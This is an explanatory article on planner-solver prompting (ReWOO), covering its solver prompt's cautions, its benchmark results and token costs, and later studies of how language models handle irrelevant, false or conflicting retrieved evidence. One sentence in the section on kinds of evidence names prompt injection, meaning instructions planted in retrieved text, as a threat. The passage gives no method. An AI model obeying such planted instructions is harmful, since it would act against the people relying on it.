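# Planner-solver prompting and unreliable evidence in language models

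## How a planner-solver prompt works

Planner-solver prompting uses a language model to answer questions that need outside information, splitting the work among three roles. A planner breaks the task into steps and names a tool to supply evidence for each one. Workers, which are tools or other models, carry out the steps and return what they find. A solver, itself a language model, then receives the task, the plan and the evidence and writes the answer. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), short for "Reasoning WithOut Observation", uses these names for the three roles. Its solver prompt includes a warning to use the plans and evidence "with caution". The evidence may be wrong, and the solver cannot look anything up again.

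A *language model* is a program that continues text by producing likely next words, a piece at a time. Its input, the *prompt*, has to hold everything specific to the job, from the instructions to any documents. Without documents, the model answers from its *stored knowledge*, which is what training left in its weights (the numbers that define the model). Stored knowledge stops where the training data stops. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, list the usual consequences for a model working alone: factual errors, no access to current information, and trouble with exact computation.

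A *tool call* gets around some of this. The model writes a short command in an agreed format, such as `Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito]`, and ordinary software detects the command, runs the search and puts the result into a later prompt. In a related method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search system fetches documents and the model answers with them in its prompt. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a model's "parametric memory" (its stored knowledge) to a searchable memory. Replacing the searchable memory updated what the system could answer as the world changed. The two memories can contradict each other, and according to *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026), models settle such conflicts inconsistently, sometimes in favour of stored knowledge.

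In planner-solver prompting, the evidence can be a document, a number from a calculator, or a sentence from a second language model.

### Planning before looking

Xu and colleagues set out to improve on *ReAct* (2022), in which a model thinks, acts, observes the result and repeats. Formally, *ReAct* enlarges the model's set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. At any turn, the model can either call a tool or write a "thought", a plain-language note about what it has found and what to try next. Each thought can take account of everything the tools have returned so far. But language model services like those Xu and colleagues used keep no memory between calls, so the software must resend the instructions, the worked examples and the whole history at every step.

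ReWOO removes the loop by having the planner write every step before any tool runs. The workers then fill in the results, and the solver runs at the end. This saves text because the system needs only one call to the planner and one to the solver, plus whatever the tools themselves use, however many steps the plan has.

In a planner-solver prompt, nobody revises the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses the label "predefined" for this arrangement. The agent commits to a complete, ordered sequence of steps before execution, and keeps the rest of the plan even if a step fails or produces something unexpected. Other agents may change the next step, or all the remaining ones, after each result. Hu and colleagues draw a similar line between "interleaved" methods, which start with *ReAct*, and "decoupled" methods, which start with ReWOO. However, AdaPlanner, one of the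 decoupled systems in their survey, plans first and still revises the plan when it receives feedback.

Planners of this kind are in current use. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) requires a "decision-complete" plan, which leaves the executor (the worker, in ReWOO's terms) no judgment calls. Every step has to name the exact tool, the exact arguments and what to do with the result. This is difficult because the planner has to write the plan before any tool has returned a result.

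### Evidence variables

ReWOO uses placeholders so that the planner can write steps that depend on earlier results before those results exist. The plan pairs a sentence describing each step with a variable (#E1, #E2 and so on) that will hold the result. A later tool call can include an earlier variable, which the software replaces with the actual result before it runs the call.

The planner prompt in the paper teaches this with a worked example. Thomas, Toby and Rebecca worked 157 hours between them. Thomas worked *x* hours, Toby 10 hours less than twice that, and Rebecca 8 hours less than Toby. How many did Rebecca work? The plan has three steps:

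- #E1 = WolframAlpha[Solve x + (2x - 10) + ((2x - 10) - 8) = 157]
- #E2 = LLM[What is x, given #E1]
- #E3 = Calculator[(2 * #E2 - 10) - 8]

The equation simplifies to 5*x* − 28 = 157, so *x* is 37. If the first two workers run correctly, #E2 holds 37, the calculator receives (2 * 37 − 10) − 8, and Rebecca's hours come to 56. The planner could write the last line without any of these numbers because it needed only the kind of value #E2 would hold.

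That assumption can fail simply because substitution pastes text. If the second worker returns "x = 37" instead of "37", the calculator gets a garbled expression. The chipmaker NVIDIA includes a version of ReWOO in its NeMo Agent Toolkit, a software kit for building agents, and the planner prompt includes a warning against "type assumptions" because the output of earlier tools "might contain noise". *About ReWOO Agent*, part of the toolkit's documentation, presents the placeholders as a strength because they make the flow of data between steps explicit. This is true, but they also carry wrong results forward unchanged. Xu and colleagues define the variable as a store for "presumably correct evidence", and the procedure doesn't check whether that evidence is correct.

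One of the tools in the example, LLM, is another language model. The planner prompt recommends it for general knowledge and common sense, especially when the planner is confident that a model could solve the problem on its own. A worker's answer can therefore be stored knowledge or a guess, but the solver still receives it under the heading "Evidence".

### The comic book question

Xu and colleagues show a full run on a question from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require several facts. The question is who made the 1989 comic book whose film version featured the actor Jon Raymond Polito. The planner writes four steps, and the workers fill them in.

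| Variable | Purpose of the step | Tool call, as the planner writes it | What the worker returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| #E1 | Look up Polito | Wikipedia[Jon Raymond Polito] | A short biography naming several films, among them *The Rocketeer*, *The Crow* and *Gangster Squad* |
| #E2 | Identify the comic book | LLM[What is the name of the 1989 comic book? Given context: #E1] | "The Rocketeer." |
| #E3 | Look up the film version | Wikipedia[#E2 film version] | A long article on the 1991 film *The Rocketeer* |
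| #E4 | Find the comic's maker | LLM[Who made the 1989 comic book #E2? Given context: #E3] | "Dave Stevens." |

Before the third call runs, the software turns it into a search for "The Rocketeer. film version". The solver then receives the question, all four plan sentences and all four results, and writes "Dave Stevens."

The answer is wrong. The 1989 comic book is *The Crow*, by James O'Barr, and Polito played a pawnbroker in the 1994 film adaptation. Stevens created the Rocketeer, but the character first appeared in 1982. Xu and colleagues print the run without comment to illustrate the method, although they mark a wrong answer in another run in the same appendix.

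The mistake happens at #E2. Polito's biography mentions no comic books and gives a date for only one of the films, *Big Eyes* (2014), so the worker had to use stored knowledge or guess, and it returned the first film on the list. We can't tell from one run whether it chose that film because it came first. The third step then fetches an article about the wrong film. The fourth asks who made "the 1989 comic book The Rocketeer", and gets the natural reply despite the false premise. The solver ends up with three pieces of evidence that agree, but all three depend on the unsupported answer at #E2.

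The solver could in principle have caught the error. The biography in #E1 mentions *The Crow*, and a model with knowledge of the comic could have made the connection. The article in #E3 also mentions that Stevens sold the film rights to the character in 1983, which is hard to reconcile with a comic book from 1989. But the solver's prompt, as printed in the paper, shows only the plan sentence and the result for each step, and leaves out the tool call. The words "The Rocketeer." appear next to a sentence about searching for more information on the 1989 comic book, with no sign that the "search" was a second model's reply to a question that could not be answered from its context.

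*ReAct* does no better here. In the paper's run of the same question, the model reads the same biography, then lists seven of Polito's films and decides to search for *The Rocketeer* in a single thought. It reads that article, including the 1983 date, and answers Dave Stevens. The model could have changed course after reading the article but didn't, so the error isn't unique to fixed plans, though a fixed plan would have made that recovery impossible.

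A different run in the same appendix shows why a solver can't just discount evidence like this. The question asks who featured on Melanie C's single "Never Be The Same Again" and died in a car accident in 2002. The first step, a Wikipedia search for the singer, fails and returns a list of similar page titles. The software pastes that failure message into the next call as context, and the worker model still answers "Lisa Left Eye Lopes". The answer is correct and almost certainly came from stored knowledge, since her name isn't in the list. In both runs the solver receives a short, confident phrase under the heading "Evidence", but only in this one is the phrase true.

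### What the solver's prompt asks for

The solver prompt in the paper is only a few lines long. In order, it contains:

1. An instruction to solve the task or problem.
2. A statement of where the material came from: "we" have made a step-by-step plan and retrieved evidence for each part of it.
3. The warning: "Use them with caution since long evidence might contain irrelevant information."
4. The plans and the evidence, in pairs.
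5. A second instruction, to solve the task "according to provided Evidence above".
6. A rule about form: "Respond with the answer directly with no extra words."
7. The task itself.

The word "them" in the third line refers to both the plans and the evidence, but the reason that follows applies only to long evidence, which may include irrelevant material. The planner prompt describes the Wikipedia tool in nearly the same terms, as returning long responses that might contain some irrelevant information, so the solver's warning is probably about that tool's output. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu and colleagues report that the warning improves overall performance, which they attribute to the solver's own ability to solve simple tasks or partly make up for failures by the planner or the workers. Making up for a failed worker requires the solver to decide that something in its prompt is false, not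 just to skip irrelevant paragraphs.

In the comic book run, the long evidence did no harm. The solver ignored the irrelevant details in the *Rocketeer* article, such as casting disputes, a toy line and box office figures. The harm came from two of the shortest items in the prompt, "The Rocketeer." and "Dave Stevens.", and a warning about long evidence gives no reason to double-check those.

Lines three and five also conflict. Suppose the solver's stored knowledge includes James O'Barr and *The Crow*. Caution is then a reason to answer "James O'Barr", while an instruction to answer according to the evidence is a reason to answer "Dave Stevens". The prompt has no rule for choosing between them. Line six allows the solver to write only the answer, so it can't add that the evidence looks doubtful or show how it weighed the two names. Many newer models work through a problem in separate text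 before they reply, so they may still weigh the names, but the answer "Dave Stevens" reads the same whether the model checked the dates or copied the last line of evidence.

A second wording has circulated almost as long as the first. It appears in the solver prompt in *rewoo*, the documentation page for the method in Lagent, an open-source library for building agents. The prompt describes the plans and evidence as things that "might be helpful" and includes the warning that "some of these information contain noise so you should trust them with caution." This warning, which did not originate with Lagent, appears word for word in the code behind Hugging Face's *ReWOO-Demo*, a public demonstration of the method, in files uploaded from the account of Binfeng Xu, the first author of the ReWOO paper.

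A solver should leave out irrelevant evidence and believe the rest, but it should doubt untrustworthy evidence even when it bears directly on the question. Only the second warning covers "Dave Stevens." That warning is also blunter, since the English text states that some of the information contains noise, where the paper has "might". Lagent's Chinese version of the same prompt uses "may", and asks the solver to *use* the material carefully instead of to *trust* it carefully. "Noise" is still vague, since it could mean stray text as easily as false statements, and neither wording indicates which items are suspect or how often the workers get things wrong.

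Lagent's prompt also drops the instruction to answer according to the evidence, which removes the most obvious contradiction, but it keeps the ban on extra words. It gives the question both before and after the evidence, so the solver processes the evidence with the question already in context. The paper's version puts the task last.

NVIDIA ships the paper's wording in its toolkit. The reference page *nat.agent.rewoo_agent.prompt* for version 1.4, online in July 2026, shows a solver prompt with the same warning about long evidence, the same instruction to answer according to that evidence and the same ban on extra words. In version 1.1, NVIDIA had copied the paper's opening sentences unchanged. By version 1.4, it had replaced "step-by-step Plan" with "some Plans ahead" but kept the warning unchanged.

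The layout differs from the paper's. NVIDIA puts these instructions in a system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's message, and puts the plan and the task in the message itself. The instruction to use the "Evidence above" therefore comes before the evidence. This is probably harmless, since a capable model will interpret the line correctly, but the wording looks as if it was carried over without being rethought. NVIDIA's *Configure the ReWOO Agent*, from the documentation for version 1.5, advises against the method where tool outputs are uncertain. It also describes optional settings that let developers replace the solver prompt or add their own instructions.

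## What the first planner-solver experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested ReWOO in the spring of 2023, mainly with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then ran the free version of ChatGPT. Current models are far stronger, so the scores are out of date. But the experiments are still relevant because developers continue to copy the solver prompt that was published with them.

The study compared four ways of using the same model. *Direct prompting* gives it only the question. *Chain-of-thought prompting* asks it to think step by step and shows it one worked example, but gives it no tools. *ReAct* and ReWOO had the same tools as each other on each benchmark. They also got the same example questions, written out in each method's own format.

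The benchmarks HotpotQA, TriviaQA (general trivia) and GSM8K (school arithmetic) had 1,000 questions each. Xu and colleagues hid the reading passages that accompany TriviaQA so that the model had to search. StrategyQA had 300 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and PhysicsQuestions had 53 from high school physics. In SportsUnderstanding, the task is to judge whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. Xu and colleagues wrote the last set, SOTUQA, about the 2023 State of the Union address, which was too recent to be in the model's stored knowledge. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference in meaning, because under exact matching "CA." would be wrong when the reference was "California".

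### Where the token saving comes from

A *token* is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, often a word or part of one, and providers charge by the token. Xu and colleagues worked out how many input tokens each method needs for a question that takes *k* steps. Let *Q* be the length of the question, *C* the instructions and *S* the worked examples. Let *r*ⱼ be the text that step *j* adds, which is a thought, an action and an observation in *ReAct*, or a plan sentence and its evidence in ReWOO. The totals are then:

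- *ReAct*: *k*(*Q* + *C* + *S*) + (*k* − 1)*r*₁ + (*k* − 2)*r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ₋₁
- ReWOO (approximately): 2*Q* + 2*C* + *S* + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ

The first total has multipliers because *ReAct* resends the text from each step in every later call. Text from the first step, for example, goes into all *k* − 1 later calls. ReWOO's planner and solver each receive the question and a set of instructions, but only the planner receives the examples and only the solver receives the results.

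For a 50-token question that needs five steps, with 200 tokens of instructions, 1,000 of examples and 150 for each step, ReAct processes 5 × 1,250 = 6,250 tokens of repeated material and 150 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1,500 tokens of earlier steps, for a total of 7,750. ReWOO processes 2,250 tokens: 100 for the question, 400 for instructions, 1,000 for examples and 750 for the steps. Of the 5,500 tokens saved, 4,000 come from not repeating the examples and only 750 from not repeating earlier steps. The saving on earlier steps grows with the square of the number of steps, so the gap widens on longer tasks. At ten steps, ReAct processes 19,250 tokens and ReWOO processes 3,000.

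The measured gap on HotpotQA was larger still. ReAct used 9,795 tokens per question and ReWOO used 1,986, about a fifth as many, which cut the cost of a thousand questions from $19.59 to $3.97. One reason is that ReAct's worked examples have to include observations, which can be long Wikipedia passages, while ReWOO's examples include none. Unlike the formulas, the measured totals also include tokens used by tools that are language models.

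### Scores with and without evidence

The table gives accuracy in percent, as judged by GPT-4, and the average number of tokens per question for the two methods with tools.

| Benchmark | Direct | Chain of thought | *ReAct* | ReWOO | Tokens, *ReAct* | Tokens, ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
| TriviaQA | 80.6 | 78.6 | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
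| GSM8K | 26.8 | 67.4 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 56.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| PhysicsQuestions | 52.8 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 2,163 | 1,226 |
| SportsUnderstanding | 68.0 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 1,720 | 854 |
| SOTUQA | 52.7 | 60.8 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

ReWOO beats *ReAct* in every row, but several of the margins are small. ReWOO leads by one question on PhysicsQuestions (35 right against 34), four questions in a thousand on GSM8K, and sixteen in a thousand on HotpotQA. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, and with a thousand questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two. Under exact matching, *ReAct* leads on HotpotQA, 32.2 to 30.4. ReWOO's 7.2-point lead on TriviaQA is much harder to attribute to chance. The safest reading is that ReWOO did about as well as *ReAct*, and sometimes better, while using far fewer tokens.

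Xu and colleagues report an "absolute" accuracy gain of 4.4% averaged over the six public benchmarks, but the average gain calculated from their scores is 2.6 percentage points. The larger figure looks like a relative gain, since 2.6 is about 4.5% of *ReAct*'s average score. The 8% gain reported on SOTUQA also looks relative, since it corresponds to 5.4 points. The reported average token saving of 64% is correct for the pooled total, which HotpotQA dominates, but the average of the six percentage savings is 51%.

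ReWOO compares less well with prompting that uses no tools. On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought prompting used 482 tokens and no evidence, and came within a point of ReWOO. On GSM8K, it beat ReWOO by five points. On TriviaQA, direct prompting scored 80.6 against ReWOO's 66.6, so the model must have answered at least 140 questions correctly by itself that it got wrong when given a plan and evidence. Direct prompting also beat ReWOO on SportsUnderstanding, by 6.7 points.

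Xu and colleagues took results like these as a reason to study surplus tools, and they found that accuracy on HotpotQA tended to fall as they added more. Surplus tools can't fully explain the TriviaQA result, because the system had only two tools there, Wikipedia and a second language model. A simpler explanation is that gpt-3.5-turbo already knew most of the trivia, but the procedure gave the solver something worse to work from, such as a failed search, an article about the wrong thing or a bad guess by the worker. The solver relied on this material because it was told to answer according to the evidence. The scores are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, since they count only final answers and don't show how many of the 140 questions involved false evidence and how many merely had nothing useful in the prompt.

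SOTUQA shows the opposite pattern to TriviaQA. The model's stored knowledge was not enough, and ReWOO's evidence raised the score from 52.7 to 70.2. So a solver that always relied on its evidence, or always on its memory, would have done badly on one of the two datasets.

### When every tool returned nothing

One experiment comes close to testing what a solver does when its evidence is worthless. Xu and colleagues reran HotpotQA but made every tool return the text "No evidence found." ReAct's score fell from 40.8 to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4 to 13.2. They concluded that ReWOO is "relatively robust" to tool failure, which is true compared with ReAct.

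But the same model scored 37.8 when given only the question. A solver that detected the empty evidence and answered from stored knowledge should have scored close to that. The cautious solver scored 13.2, about a third as much. Even that score may overstate how often it used stored knowledge, because HotpotQA includes comparison questions, where a guess between two options is often right. The cautious solver therefore mostly did not fall back on stored knowledge.

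ReAct's score of zero probably has a different cause. In its ordinary failures, Xu and colleagues often saw the model alternate between two failing tools until it ran out of room. ReAct used 851 more tokens per question than usual when every tool failed, which fits this pattern. ReWOO can't get stuck this way because its plan ends and the solver then has to write something. Some of ReWOO's advantage in this test may therefore come from always reaching an answer rather than from judging evidence better.

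The solver's prompt contains the usual instructions and a list of plan sentences, each followed by "No evidence found." The most likely cause of the solver's poor performance is the line that asks for an answer "according to provided Evidence above". Taken literally, this line leaves the solver nothing to answer with, so a reply such as "No evidence found" or "Unknown" follows the instruction most closely. No other line permits the solver to use stored knowledge.

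The warning probably didn't help, because it concerns long evidence and the failure message has only three words. It could have done harm, since a model told to be careful may decline to answer. The ban on extra words looks less important, because direct prompting scored 37.8 with answers that must also have been short. It used only about 55 tokens per question, including the question itself.

The repetition might also matter, because the solver could treat four failure messages in a row as a finding that the answer doesn't exist, while a single one seems easy to overlook. In one of the paper's sample runs, a user asks for a stock to buy, the market tool returns a recommendation and the trading tool returns "No evidence found". The solver's answer repeats the recommendation but leaves out the failed trade.

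The experiment can't separate these explanations because Xu and colleagues changed only the tools and left the solver's prompt alone. They also don't report what the solver wrote, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish declining to answer from inventing names. Inventing names would be the worse problem, since a solver that declined would be following its instructions, and for some users that would be better than a guess from memory. A follow-up experiment could keep the failure messages, change one line of the prompt at a time and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

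The test is also harsher than an ordinary outage because "every tool" includes the worker language model, which left the solver as the only component that could supply stored knowledge. In the Melanie C run, only the Wikipedia search failed, and the worker model gave the solver the right name. A system that loses its search engine but keeps its worker models might score well above 13.2.

### The hand-labelled failures

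Xu and colleagues also randomly sampled 100 wrong answers from each method on HotpotQA and labelled the causes by hand. A failure could have several labels, so the columns add up to more than 100.

| Label | What it covers | *ReAct* | ReWOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad reasoning | The reasoning misleads or strays from the question | 76 | 51 |
| Tool inefficacy | Wikipedia can't retrieve pertinent information | 20 | 29 |
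| Token excess | The run hits the model's limit of 4,096 tokens | 18 | 0 |
| Answer miss | Reasoning and tool results are right, but the final answer is wrong | 3 | 11 |
| Ambiguous question | The reference answer is wrong or outdated, or several answers are valid | 17 | 17 |

In the 11 answer misses, the plan was sound and the evidence supported the right answer, but the solver still wrote a wrong one. ReWOO got 576 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so if the sample is representative, this happened on roughly 60 of them. Xu and colleagues suggest that a better solver prompt, or a simple worked example for the solver, could reduce these errors. They don't say whether caution played a part. It might have, since a solver that distrusts good evidence would make this kind of error, but a careless solver would make it too.

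The list has no label for false evidence that the solver believed. The comic book run would presumably count as bad reasoning or tool inefficacy, even though the immediate problem was a worker's wrong answer in the evidence. Another sample run has the same flaw. A worker model received the text of the State of the Union address, in which the president congratulates Chuck Schumer on another term as Senate Majority Leader. It returned a summary with Mitch McConnell as majority leader and Schumer as minority leader. The labels don't show how often a solver faced a contradiction like that, or which version it accepted.

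If 17% of ReWOO's failures involve a faulty reference answer or a question with several valid answers, that is nearly 100 questions in the benchmark, about six times ReWOO's lead over *ReAct*.

### The untested claim about caution

Xu and colleagues claim that the warning in the solver prompt improves overall performance, but no published number supports this. Testing the claim would take two runs that differ only in the warning. They varied the prompting method, the number of tools, whether the tools worked, and the models, including smaller ones as the planner. They report no run with a different solver prompt. They may well have tried the prompt with and without the warning during development, but a reader can't tell how large any improvement was, on which questions it appeared, or whether it would appear again in a second run.

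The explanation that the solver can partly make up for earlier failures is plausible in some cases. In one SportsUnderstanding item, the task is to judge whether it is plausible that Jorge Soler "entered the attacking zone". ReWOO's only evidence was a line from Google about Soler's career batting statistics. The solver correctly answered "Implausible", since Soler plays baseball and the attacking zone belongs to ice hockey. The evidence doesn't mention attacking zones, so the solver had to supply the link to ice hockey from stored knowledge. *ReAct* queried a second model about whether Soler had entered the attacking zone, got "Yes." and incorrectly answered "Plausible".

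So the solver could sometimes make up for poor evidence. The run with failed tools suggests that it usually didn't when it had no evidence. But both results came from prompts that included the warning, so they can't show what effect the warning had.

The wording still spread to *Reasoning without Observation*, a tutorial from the agent-software company LangChain. It uses the same solver prompt, with both the caution line and the instruction to answer according to the evidence. The missing comparison would need to include bad evidence, because good evidence can hide the effect of an instruction. In *RAG-Stress* (2026), for example, GPT-5.6's average scores on HotpotQA questions with clean evidence differed by only 0.1 points between a "Strict" and a "Soft" instruction.

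### Later comparisons on newer models

In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) ran ReWOO, *ReAct* and a third method, Reflexion, on GPT-5-mini. Each of the 1,000 test cases contains a workplace problem hidden among about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents. The system has to find the relevant documents, name the problem and choose an action to fix it. On a scale from 0 to 1, ReWOO scored 0.25 for finding documents, against 0.12 for *ReAct* and 0.13 for Reflexion. It also scored highest for choosing the action, at 0.11 against 0.06 and 0.05. The three methods almost never named the problem correctly.

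ReWOO still outperformed ReAct, but both did poorly compared with a plain model given all the documents in its prompt. In this setup, GPT-5 scored 0.65 for finding documents and 0.40 for choosing the action, and Pasternak and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini came close. The task is hard for any planner because it isn't clear at the outset what to look for. Pasternak and colleagues also adapted the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about ReWOO's original solver.

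*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It compares planning everything first with planning one step at a time, using four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash) on four sets of database questions and a version of HotpotQA that joins up to five questions into one. A large difference from ReWOO is that the planner may write a new plan when a tool call fails.

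With that repair, Otani and colleagues found no general advantage in going step by step, and planning first cut input tokens by a factor of two to three in most settings. The HotpotQA results were more mixed. Planning first did slightly better with GPT-5-mini (60.5% against 59.3%) and Gemini-3-Flash (54.5% against 51.9%), but worse with GPT-4.1-mini (57.2% against 60.4%) and clearly worse with Qwen3-235B (51.7% against 61.5%). The last two differences remained in a regression that controlled for question complexity. The reduction in input tokens was also smaller on HotpotQA, a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, because the prompt described only two tools.

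The looping that Xu and colleagues saw in 2023 still happens. On this version of HotpotQA, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of cases when it worked step by step, compared with 5.9% when it planned first. Otani and colleagues then weakened the search tool so that it returned one document instead of ten, which made empty results more common. Repeated calls rose to 66.9% step by step and 13.9% with a full plan, while accuracy fell by 19 points and 6.5 points respectively. The other three models showed no such advantage from planning first, and GPT-5-mini did better step by step. These planners could try again after a failure, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show how a current solver would cope with the 2023 prompt and only failure messages to read.

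## Irrelevant, false and conflicting evidence

Failure messages are recognizable, but workers more often return readable text with something wrong in it. How the solver should respond depends on what is wrong. For example, Chuck Schumer was majority leader of the US Senate in February 2023, but a worker in one of the ReWOO paper's sample runs named Mitch McConnell.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What the solver should do |
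|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, off topic | A passage about coral reefs | Skip it |
| Irrelevant, on topic | An explanation of how senators elect their leaders | Skip it |
| False | The worker's summary, with McConnell as majority leader | Reject it |
| Outdated | An article from 2020 that calls McConnell the majority leader | Check the date and set it aside |
| Partly right | A profile that names Schumer but has him taking the post in 2019 (it was 2021) | Use the name and leave the date |
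| Conflicting | The president's speech, which names Schumer, next to the worker's summary | Work out which source is better, or report the disagreement |

False evidence supports a wrong answer to the question, whereas irrelevant evidence does not. Conflict arises between documents, so a speech that is fine by itself can conflict with a summary presented alongside it. Retrieved text can also contain instructions addressed to the model, which is known as prompt injection. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the threats to automated fact-checking.

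### Hard cases

A passage can be false evidence even if every statement in it is true. For example, state senates also have majority leaders. In February 2023 New York's was Andrea Stewart-Cousins, and an article from Albany could reasonably call her "the Senate majority leader". The whole article gives a solver enough context to identify it as being about a different senate, and therefore irrelevant. But retrieval systems usually split documents into short passages, and a passage that doesn't include the word "Albany" supports a wrong answer.

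Shared names cause the same problem. "Michael Jordan studied at the University of North Carolina" is true of the basketball player, but it is false evidence for a question about the computer scientist of the same name.

A workable test is to ask how someone would answer the question from the text alone. If they would have no answer, the text is irrelevant. If they would answer wrongly, the text is false evidence, even if nobody made a mistake in writing it.

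The test leaves some cases unclear. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples, both from a small model, ChatGLM2-6B. Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022 ($18.76 billion), the model answered $16.86 billion, which was the revenue from cars alone. Asked for the name of Apple's headset, it answered "Apple Reality Pro", from a passage about what people expected Apple to call it, although another document in the prompt gave the real name, Vision Pro. Either passage would mislead a hasty reader but not a careful one, so whether a text acts as false evidence can depend on the model reading it.

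Papers use the word "noise" for more than one of these kinds of evidence. Chen and colleagues use it for documents that are on topic but don't contain the answer. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses their benchmark but describes its noise test as covering "irrelevant or inaccurate content", which adds false content to the definition.

### One irrelevant sentence

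Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a very mild kind of bad evidence in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, and added one sentence to each that didn't affect the answer. One problem is to work out how much Maria will spend on soap in a year if each bar costs $8 and lasts two months. The added sentence is about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months.

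The correct answer is $48. With the extra sentence, chain-of-thought prompting gave $96. Least-to-most prompting, which breaks a problem into smaller questions, gave $960, and a prompt that had the model write a short program gave $192. Only the $960 answer uses the neighbour's ten months. The other two are wrong but use no number from the added sentence, so a solver may have been distracted even if the irrelevant material doesn't appear in its working.

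Shi and colleagues generated 58,052 such problems from templates and tested 4,000 of them, mainly on code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation. Adding the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting from 95.0% to 72.4%. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic. It was also lower when the sentence mentioned the problem's characters (68.3%) than when it didn't (76.6%). The size of the added number mattered less.

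The reported drop is probably a little too large. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompts had already solved, so some of the 95% was luck, and any change to the wording might have lowered it. They didn't test a harmless rewording for comparison. The gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences avoids this problem, since both sets contain an added sentence.

Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 original problems a method solved under every added sentence. With the plain prompts and a single attempt, the best method solved 18%, and chain-of-thought prompting solved 6%. This measure is very strict, because each problem had about 40 variants, and a model that got each one right 99% of the time, independently, would pass on only about two thirds of the problems. When they sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was right 99.7% of the time,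 and a majority vote raised chain-of-thought accuracy to 88.1%. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information also helped.

Newer models still have this weakness. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built arithmetic problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant material and found that this material affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, tested open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 on Shi and colleagues' problems. Adding one irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy from 64% to 47% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 66% to 38% for Mistral-7B. Greater size helped only sometimes. On a simpler measure, whether the first token of the answer was right, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 57.8% to 40.8% and Qwen2.5-72B from 90.0% to 84.0%. These models are well behind the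 best of 2026, so the figures don't show how much accuracy a current frontier model would lose.

### Documents on the right topic

A search engine rarely returns a passage about coral reefs to a question about the Senate. It returns passages about the Senate, some of which don't contain the answer. Chen and colleagues built their Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark, or RGB, around this problem. They wrote questions from recent news, so that the models would have to rely on documents, and collected the documents with Google. Each question came with five. RGB has four separate tests:

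- *Noise robustness*: some documents contain the answer and the rest are merely on topic.
- *Negative rejection*: no document contains the answer, and the model should decline.
- *Information integration*: the question has several parts, with the answers in different documents.
- *Counterfactual robustness*: the documents give a wrong answer to a question that the model can answer from stored knowledge.

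ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) handled moderate noise well. On the English questions, it scored 96.3% with no noisy documents, 90.0% with three out of five and 76.0% with four out of five. It was worse at declining to answer, which it did only 45% of the time when all five documents were noise, even on a lenient count. On questions with several parts, it scored 55% with no noisy documents and 34% with two. Chen and colleagues suspect that the documents for one part of a question act as noise for the other.

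In the noise test, each noisy document replaces one that contains the answer. When four of the five documents are noisy, the model has more distractions but also only one source of the answer instead of five, and the score doesn't separate the two effects. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) has the same problem because it replaced retrieved passages with random ones. That experiment also used a small, older model, FLAN-T5-base, with room for only 512 tokens.

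Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, used a cleaner design. They always included the passage with the answer and added others alongside it. Their "distracting" passages were those the search system ranked highest among the passages without the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoléon's horse, a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse would count as distracting.

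A single distracting passage cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 56.4% to 42.8%. With eighteen distracting passages, accuracy was 37.8% when the right passage came last, next to the question, and 18.0% when it was in the middle. A single distracting passage from a search system trained to tell near misses from real answers lowered accuracy more, to 40.7%, perhaps because the near misses that get past a better search system are more convincing.

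### When random documents seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues also found that adding random Wikipedia passages to the prompt improved some models' accuracy, though they had expected it to do harm. When Llama 2 had four retrieved passages, filling the rest of the prompt with random ones raised its accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. The paper's widely quoted "35%" is the relative gain; the absolute gain is 6.6 percentage points. Even strings of random words helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that a short prompt can make a model's attention collapse onto too few tokens, and that padding prevents this.

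Adding random passages to the right one did not always help. When the right passage came first, far from the question, random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to about 34%. Falcon, another of the models, gained nothing from them.

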